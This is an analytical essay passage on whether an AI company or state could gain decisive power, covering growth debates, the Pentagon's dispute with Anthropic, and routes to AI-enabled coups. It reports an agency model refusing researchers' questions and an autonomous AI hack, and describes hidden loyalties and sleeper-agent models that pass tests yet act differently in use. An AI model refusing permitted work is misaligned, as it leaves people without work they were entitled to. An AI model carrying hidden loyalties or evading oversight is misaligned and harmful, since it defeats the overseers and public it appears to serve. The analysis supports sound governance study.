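In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get ahead by being the first to automate its research, then use its better algorithms to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. If AI did nearly all the world's mental work, a company with this monopoly would control nearly all of that work.

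The leading company would also need factories, machines and other physical capital, almost all of which other people own. Davidson values the world's stock at about $400 trillion, so even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy more than half of it. The company would instead have to build machines that build more machines before a competitor caught up.

Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else's existing stock. But he estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrives. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

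Davidson later decided that his analysis had started from too early a point. The company would begin its industrial expansion after a software explosion, with AI far beyond the first AGI, so a doubling time of a month became more plausible. A company would also find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its competitors, because one management could decide what to sell. He still considers the outcome unlikely, because the company would need a strong monopoly, machines that reproduced very quickly and a government that did not intervene.

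### The dispute with Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo replied that Davidson had overestimated diffusion, and the two debated the point in writing. They disagreed first about whether copying would speed up as much as invention. Kokotajlo thought leaks, spying and reverse engineering would continue at roughly human speed. If a country's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to learn to copy a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to become rarer as AI systems replaced the people who knew the secrets.

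Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier can use AI too and starts with extra clues. He was thinking of a country that could use the leader's AI or a slightly worse system, while Kokotajlo had in mind people without comparable AI. Kokotajlo agreed that if other countries had similarly capable AI, copying might speed up almost as much as invention, but he did not expect them to have it in time.

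A model from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, helps to show what depends on this. Gan's follower makes progress through its own research and by copying, which closes a certain share of the remaining gap each month. If none of the speeds change, the gap settles at:

(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ share of the gap that copying closes each month

Suppose the leader gains 10 units of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 4, and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 60 units, or six months of the leader's progress. If all research then becomes ten times as fast but copying does not speed up, the gap grows to 600 units and the follower stays six months behind. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at 60 units, which the leader now covers in 18 days. Kokotajlo's conclusion requires something close to the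 600-unit case.

But copying helps a follower less as it gets closer to the leader, because there is less left to copy and it has to rely more on its own research. Gan illustrates this with a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. Both figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model fits them only if copying supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at first. A country that relied this heavily on copying could stay within reach of the leader but would struggle to overtake it.

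Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about the value of a six-month lead. Kokotajlo argued that at 100 times normal speed, six months would be like a 50-year lead in military technology. Davidson based his own estimate on the takeoff in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo had written with colleagues, in which a six-month lead meant about a million times as much effective compute. He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He accepted that a country using the follower's AI might then be too slow to copy the leader's products.

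But Davidson expected the software explosion to run out eventually, after which other countries could obtain equally good AI. They would then have time to catch up if building the new factories and robots took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial stages to overlap, so that the leader would have more than half of the useful industry before its rivals had comparable AI. This would require robots and factories to multiply within months.

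They also disagreed about suppliers such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because if the leading AI company refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the next one. Much of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads or on machines with no internet connection, so it would be hard to steal. Buying from ASML's own suppliers and building rival machines would take the AI company months. Governments could also tax the new factories in their countries.

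Kokotajlo replied that a company with superhuman AI could get around an uncooperative supplier such as ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring away its staff, and that few other suppliers would be as hard to replace. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might keep everyone else from developing comparable AI for years, for instance through sabotage. ASML would then have no other customer to wait for. Its bargaining power depends on a competitor being close behind the leader and on the leader being unable to replace ASML's machines quickly.

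By the end, Davidson found it more plausible that one company could outgrow the world, but he would still have bet against it. Kokotajlo thought even a small country could do so with a large enough head start, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

### Nuclear weapons and the economists' forecasts

Economic dominance may not give a country power over an enemy with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this objection to Davidson. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the US cannot impose its will on either, because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. Davidson answered that such a large economic lead would probably bring technology that could eventually disable those weapons, although he called this more speculative.

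Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the first country to develop AGI could completely dominate the others. A leader that could not disable its rivals' nuclear weapons might lack a decisive strategic advantage even if it had most of the world's wealth.

Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate nearly enough for Davidson's argument to work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was that the US economy would grow about 2.5% a year. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in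 2050 was only 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

The economists gave several reasons. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Businesses also take time to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity and computers. Some work would still depend on people. Several respondents doubted that any developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, because none has done so before.

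*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says growth forecasts vary so widely mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. The survey suggests this is only part of the explanation, because the economists predicted modest growth even when they assumed very capable AI and robots.

AI has progressed faster since the survey closed in February 2026, which is a reason to take the rapid scenario more seriously. This progress is much weaker evidence against the economists' point that physical construction is slow.

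If they are right about growth, a country could not outgrow the world nearly as quickly as Davidson describes. At 3.5% a year, the 14-year lead in his example would make one economy only about 1.6 times as large as the other. But a software explosion could happen in existing data centres, with little immediate effect on national output. The leading project could then have a large advantage in hacking or weapons design while the economy around it grew at an ordinary rate.

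## Could an AI company become too strong for its own government?

A company with a large enough lead in hacking or weapons design could threaten its own government without owning much of the world's wealth. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a private developer might get into that position.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra expects defence against AI to require AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Once AI can find flaws in software faster than people can fix them, programmers need AI to keep up. Auditors may need it to spot fraud at a volume and speed no human could follow. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run armies.

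A government can tolerate this as long as several companies sell equally good systems, because it can replace a supplier it distrusts. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI speeds up research enough once it matches human researchers, the company ahead at that point might soon have systems that no other AI could defend against. People would then have to rely on that company's own AI, Claude in Cotra's example, to protect them from it.

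If the company sells its best model, the police and the army will depend on a single supplier. The company might have trained the model to put its own values, or its chief executive's orders, above the official chain of command. Cotra compares this to a government run entirely by foreign double agents. The company could instead keep the model for itself. It would then have a vast workforce of superhuman researchers that nobody else could hire, and it might develop weapons that threatened the US military. She considers this plausible, but only if takeoff is fast enough for the company to pull ahead before competitors catch up.

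### The argument from state force

In its January 2026 note on world government, Forethought took the opposite view, that the state can watch a company grow and use its greater force to take control. If a private company is about to build AGI first, Forethought expects the government to step in, which would produce a hastily set up government project. A reader who replied to Cotra also thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than her scenario, and worried that it would concentrate power in the executive branch instead.

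The two arguments mostly apply at different times. Early on, a developer depends on buildings, electricity and staff, all of which the police can reach. Cotra is concerned with a later stage, when the company's systems outclass anything the state can use against it. The government would have to act before that stage. It would need to notice what was happening in time, manage without the company's model and be willing to use its power.

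### What a government could notice

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, could be hard for outsiders to detect. In a software explosion, the developer could switch a data centre from serving customers to running thousands of AI researchers, and the building would look much the same from outside. A cloud company that rented out the chips would know how many the developer was using, but not necessarily what for.

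A warning would most likely come from employees. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that a project could use AI to develop weapons without any human workers who might expose it. The same would apply to AI research. As a company automated more of its work, fewer people could warn anyone.

In 2026, the US government learned about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, because Anthropic told it. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that wanted an advantage over the state would have good reason to withhold such information.

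### What US law allows

Most of the legal powers the government has recently used against a developer are those of a customer, who can buy from someone else. Two laws also let the government exclude a supplier from military work as a "supply chain risk".

In 2010, Congress passed a law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared attacks on military computer systems through the global technology industry. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives federal agencies a similar power over contractors and subcontractors. Neither law gives the government a model's weights or any say in how a company trains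 its next model.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the government demand information from companies and inspect their records and premises. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is less clear whether the act could force a company to retrain a model, rather than supply an existing one.

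The president has less freedom to seize a company outright. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills on his own authority. Congress could pass a law authorising a takeover, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. A company that was improving its AI week by week could make further progress in the time this took.

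### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best test so far of an AI company's strength against its own government began as a contract dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses".

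Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough. It also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that existing law did not address what AI had made possible. Pentagon officials objected that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said Anthropic had expected the military to call the company in real time if the military needed an exception.

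On 24 February 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government then took several measures against the company:

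| Measure | Intended effect | Position on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, 24 February | Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | Hegseth did not carry it out |
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Stop every federal agency from using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out | District court ruled against it |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | District court ruled against it |
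| Designation under the 2010 law, 3 March | Exclude Anthropic from sensitive military systems | District court ruled against it |
| Designation under the 2018 law, 3 March | Exclude Anthropic's products from the military supply chain | Appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. Within about a month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first three measures that the government had put into effect, and in August she ruled against them. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott by contractors.

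Lin doubted that officials had feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic.

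The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. They upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary.

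Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the courts could reach opposite results. The appeals judges held that the 2018 law requires only a reasonable concern about the product. They did not dispute that the 2010 law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge thought both laws require a bad motive.

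The two courts also relied on different accounts of the facts. The appeals court gave weight to evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said Anthropic had worked promptly to fix a 2025 problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The district court also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in an operation that another executive had questioned.

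On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, based on three earlier cases (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

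For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies may use it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic prohibited using it for battlefield management and weapons development, a broader ban than the two restrictions described in the San Francisco case.

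### Who came out stronger?

The government was willing to act, and several agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's directive. But officials were responding to a known refusal, not to secret progress inside the company. Excluding Anthropic also reduced the military's access to its models, and the same measure would do little against a company that had already decided to keep its best model to itself.

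The military depended on Claude, but it had alternatives. According to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Hegseth could still end the relationship because, he said, he had "many other vendors to choose from". OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break. In Cotra's scenario, no other supplier would have a comparable model.

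Anthropic could not have switched off the Pentagon's copy of Claude during a battle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that once the company had delivered a model to the Pentagon, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see what users asked. Anthropic's influence came from training the model beforehand and from the terms of the contract. A government can therefore keep using a copy it already has, even if it falls out with the developer.

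That protection would weaken in an intelligence explosion, because the copy would quickly become outdated. Trump allowed a six-month phase-out, and at the 2025 pace, effective compute doubled about twice in that time. At ten times that pace, it would double about 20 times, a roughly millionfold increase. The Pentagon would still have its old model, but it might be useless against the new one.

Losing military business did not cripple Anthropic either. The company told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. With only the 2018-law designation still in force, it raised $81.3 billion in its November stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government remained far stronger in the ordinary sense, and it never tried to seize Anthropic's computers or force it to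 train a different model. The dispute supports Forethought's view that a government will confront a company, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a government could control a company with a decisive lead.

### Three routes to a coup

If a country's army already ran on a company's software, the company would not have to defeat that army. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. Those responsible could be company executives, military officials or the head of state, so putting the company under government control would not remove the danger.

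One route is to make AI systems loyal to a single person. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. If AI systems that obeyed only the ruler replaced these people, the ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Forethought thinks this could happen without anyone openly deciding to abandon the law. Suppose a military buys robot soldiers in a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody specifies which comes first, some might carry out an illegal order.

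Another route is to give AI systems **hidden loyalties**, so that they would appear to serve the public while secretly advancing someone else's interests. A chief executive whose researchers were all obedient AI systems could tell them to build this loyalty into the next model. That model could pass it on to its successors, including systems the army later bought. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

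Hidden loyalties would be difficult to find with the tests the Pentagon used on Claude. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies gave each new model sample tasks and compared its behaviour with what they expected. Lin criticised the government for not explaining why such tests would miss a hidden bias. The sleeper-agent experiments suggest one reason, which is that a model might behave well in every test but differently in use. But the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had built such a model.

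Executives or officials could also keep **exclusive access** to the most capable systems, perhaps by saying that security required it. This resembles Cotra's company that keeps its best model for itself. They might use the systems to plan a takeover, influence public opinion, hack military equipment or develop new weapons. They might not need to overpower the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

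The routes reinforce one another. People with exclusive access to a very capable model could use it to create hidden loyalties that inspectors using weaker systems could not find. All three routes require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and loyal systems are dangerous only once important institutions depend on them. The report argues that governments and companies could make the risk very low if they prepared in time. For example, a government could buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no one person directed enough of it to stage a coup.

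These routes weaken the argument that a government could control an AI company because it has more force. An army's advantage over a company's security guards matters little if the army's AI systems secretly obey the company. If the government takes over the company first, the head of state might gain the same opportunity to make those systems secretly loyal.

### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, so that none can dominate. But this would be hard to arrange, and a close race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two rules for the companies.

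The first would require a company to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Governments, rivals and independent researchers could then see what the model can do and use it to defend themselves. This would directly address secret progress and exclusive access.

The rule would be harder to apply during rapid progress. Suppose the company may test a new model for 30 days before selling it. If effective compute doubles every nine days, which is ten times the 2025 pace, then by the time customers receive the tested model, the company's latest internal model could be built with about ten times as much effective compute. Removing the testing period would close the gap but put untested models on the market.

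Selling some models to everyone is also dangerous. Anthropic introduced Mythos through a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Under Cotra's rule, criminals might have been able to buy it as soon as Anthropic's own staff started using it. Forethought recommends sharing powerful systems with several independent groups instead, which could help outsiders defend themselves without giving attackers the same tool. But someone would have to choose the groups, and the chosen groups would gain power.

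Even equal access to a model would not give everyone equal power, because the company might have far more chips to run it on than its customers. The rule would also need to specify which version the company must sell. Anthropic has already given government users a version of Claude with different safeguards from the commercial one. A company could keep a less restricted version for itself unless the rule prohibited it. A government that bought the model would still have to trust the company that trained it.

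Cotra's other rule addresses that problem. It would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that made it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to change this secretly. A model trained this way should refuse to help its maker overthrow the government. Forethought makes a similar recommendation and adds that AI researchers should refuse to build hidden loyalties into other systems.

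But the dispute with the Pentagon shows that obeying the law is not always enough. Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance of Americans because it thought the law had not caught up with AI. If some of that surveillance was legal, a model that only followed the law might have carried it out. Forethought raises the same problem with the example of an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction, even one that could later make a coup easier.

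People also disagree about what the law requires, and a model might have to act before a court could decide. Another problem is that the appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier whose model might refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorised. The Pentagon could make much the same argument for excluding a law-following model that refused an order as illegal when the Pentagon considered it legal. Congress or the courts would need to protect such refusals if they wanted the military to buy models capable of them.

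Both of Cotra's rules would require independent inspectors to check that companies complied. Besides looking at released products, inspectors would have to know which models a company used internally and examine its training data and code for hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model unnoticed.

The inspectors would face Cotra's original problem if they needed AI to check AI. Once one company was far ahead, the only system capable of examining its model might be a copy of that model. Inspection would work better if it began while several companies still had comparable systems, because inspectors could then use one company's AI to examine another's.

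## Would a national government take the project over?

A government has a reason to take over the leading AI company early, because it may be unable to if it waits too long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. By early December 2026, the US government had restricted access to some AI models, vetted the first customers of another and signed an agreement with the leading companies, but it was not running any of their projects.

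### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects officials to act once AI frightens them, for example if an AI system hacks critical infrastructure by itself or investigators find Chinese spies inside the leading companies. The companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks it is the least bad option.

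He has in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the cloud companies. He does not expect the army to employ the researchers. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner's main argument is about espionage. He doubts that any private company could stop China from stealing model weights if China made this its top intelligence priority. Protecting the weights would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, guarded data centres and help from the intelligence agencies. He thinks the need for this security almost justifies a government project by itself. But the agencies could provide much of it without deciding what the researchers work on.

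Aschenbrenner also wants a "sane chain of command" for what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. Elected governments have constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have worked for centuries, whereas OpenAI's unusual governance collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He notes that a company's chief executive whose staff AI had replaced could stage a coup without their help. But a president whose soldiers AI had replaced could do the same, which undermines Aschenbrenner's reason for trusting the older checks.

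On safety, Aschenbrenner expects competing companies to rush. He imagines researchers who get ambiguous safety results and want to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions. He thinks a government project would probably handle them better than start-ups would, but he is not confident that it would handle them well.

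Finally, he argues that the government would need very advanced AI to protect power grids from hacking, defend nuclear forces against swarms of drones, and prevent hostile states from building comparable AI. The government could buy this AI, but only while a company was willing to sell it.

### What the Manhattan Project was like

Aschenbrenner bases this forecast on a comparison with the American atomic bomb programme. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, that such a bomb might be possible. The government responded slowly. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months for research funding and then received only $6,000. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, and the first test took place in July 1945. Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond to AI in a similar way, doing little for years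 and then moving very quickly.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of the money went on plants in Tennessee and Washington state that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4% of the cost. AI developers also spend heavily on physical plant, but their money comes from private investors and customers. Anthropic alone had committed $895 billion by November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project at today's prices.

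Private companies did much of the wartime work on the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The army directed them all, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. An AI joint venture might leave the companies with much more control and ownership. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, pointing out that private companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but never possess a complete weapon.

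The army kept most Manhattan Project workers from knowing what they were making. Only a few leaders in Congress knew about the project, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The Soviet Union knew much more, partly because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed it secrets. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design.

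Government control therefore doesn't guarantee protection against spies. A stolen AI model might also be useful sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, while a government that stole model weights could run them as soon as it had enough chips.

### From nuclear tests to AI leads

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In a 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong use these dates to suggest that a government could gain sole access to a decisive technology for months or years. They note that the two fastest followers had help, since Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had taken part in it. France and China were later partly because they began their weapons programmes only in the 1950s.

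America's four-year nuclear monopoly did not let it dominate the Soviet Union. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and keeping the monopoly by force would have meant a terrible war. Shulman and Armstrong argue that a lead of the same length would matter far more in an intelligence explosion. A rival that was months behind could be many generations of technology behind, which might be enough for the leader to disarm it safely, even if it had nuclear weapons.

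If effective compute doubled ten times as fast as in 2025, it would double about every nine days. Forethought guesses that software could still improve by 12 factors of ten, or about 40 doublings, so the leader could make all those gains in roughly a year. With a four-year lead, it would finish the software explosion about three years before its nearest rival reached the starting point.

But the evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading developers are less than four months apart. At the same speed, a four-month lead is about 13 doublings, or an 8,000-fold advantage in effective compute, but the follower would reach the same limit four months later unless the leader stopped it. The nuclear dates support Shulman and Armstrong's conclusion only if a government can turn a short lead into a much longer one.

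The Manhattan Project's scientists had to consider the danger that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis after the tests supported this. Shulman and Armstrong conclude that the episode is weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because of a serious risk of catastrophe. It therefore gives little reason to hope that a government project would be cautious with AI.

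The biggest difference between the two cases is that the bomb began as a state programme, with no private bomb industry to take over, whereas frontier AI already belongs to private shareholders and is sold around the world. Buying Anthropic at its November value of about $2 trillion would cost more than 50 times as much as the Manhattan Project. The government would also have to deal with the company's customers and foreign staff, and it could not hide the company's existence. But it would acquire working models and trained researchers instead of starting from nothing.

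### Ways to take control without taking ownership

Governments have many options short of a takeover, and each gives them a different kind of control:

| Form | What the government gains | What the company keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The weights, the company's computers and the right to choose its managers | Nothing, though shareholders receive compensation | None among leading US developers |
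| Contract | Use of a model on agreed terms | Ownership, training decisions and other customers | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic |
| Licensing | Power to forbid training or release without permission | Ownership and daily management | No general US licence for AI models |
| Security rules | A say in who may see or use a model | Ownership and approved sales | Export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
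| Part ownership | A share of profits, and votes if the shares carry them | Daily management | The US government's stake in Intel |

Critics of the companies have asked for the stronger forms of government control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* favors public licensing. It argues that insurance and lawsuits work only when a company can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe, so an authority must be able to stop a dangerous model beforehand.

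President Trump has shown more interest in part ownership than in a takeover. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give the public a 5% stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A Reuters source cited in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* said Anthropic had held no talks about such a stake. When TIME asked Trump again in the autumn, he said only "I might".

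His template is the government's 2025 deal with the chipmaker Intel, in which it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares but received no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI company would bring in money without much say over what the company trains. It could also make officials less willing to delay a profitable model, because the government's shares might fall.

### What Washington has done

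On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to test frontier AI models before their release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in such testing. The National Security Agency would run classified tests, and developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine a model. Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

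Ten days later the Commerce Department used compulsion, imposing export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to cut off access for foreign nationals, including its own staff abroad, and responded by suspending both models worldwide. The company had examined an alleged way around the models' safeguards and found only minor weaknesses.

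The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity. The government had shown that it could take a leading model off the market without owning the model or passing a new law. But as Anthropic described the order, it did not prevent the company's American staff from using the models to develop better ones, the work that would drive a software explosion.

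OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 launch in June at the government's request. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials approved access customer by customer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, OpenAI called this temporary and warned against making it permanent. Altman accepted the testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

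On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to review the results. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. For now it is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord does not give the government the models' weights or the power to stop a training run.

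Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official involved in the dispute with Anthropic. The force sounds like Aschenbrenner's Project, but it will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the proper role of government. It will also recommend better ways to respond to AI incidents under existing law.

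*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter in mid-October. The force also told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 5 November the Justice Department launched its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

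The companies and officials met again on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for internal controls, and their board committees should have met to review compliance. The companies hire the auditors themselves, so a company that wanted to hide a problem would have a say in who audits it.

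Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and parts of his forecast have held up. The US government has become heavily involved, often through arrangements that are voluntary mainly in name. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out a frightening autonomous hack. But nobody has merged the leading companies or moved their core researchers to a secret site, and private money still pays for their data centres.

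He also expected competition with China to push the government into a national project. So far Trump has used that competition as a reason to leave the companies in charge. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports his argument that tighter regulation could slow them down and help Chinese firms. That could change if China took the lead or stole an important model. Without such a shock, more security rules, contracts and perhaps small government stakes look more likely than a full takeover.

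### How China directs its companies

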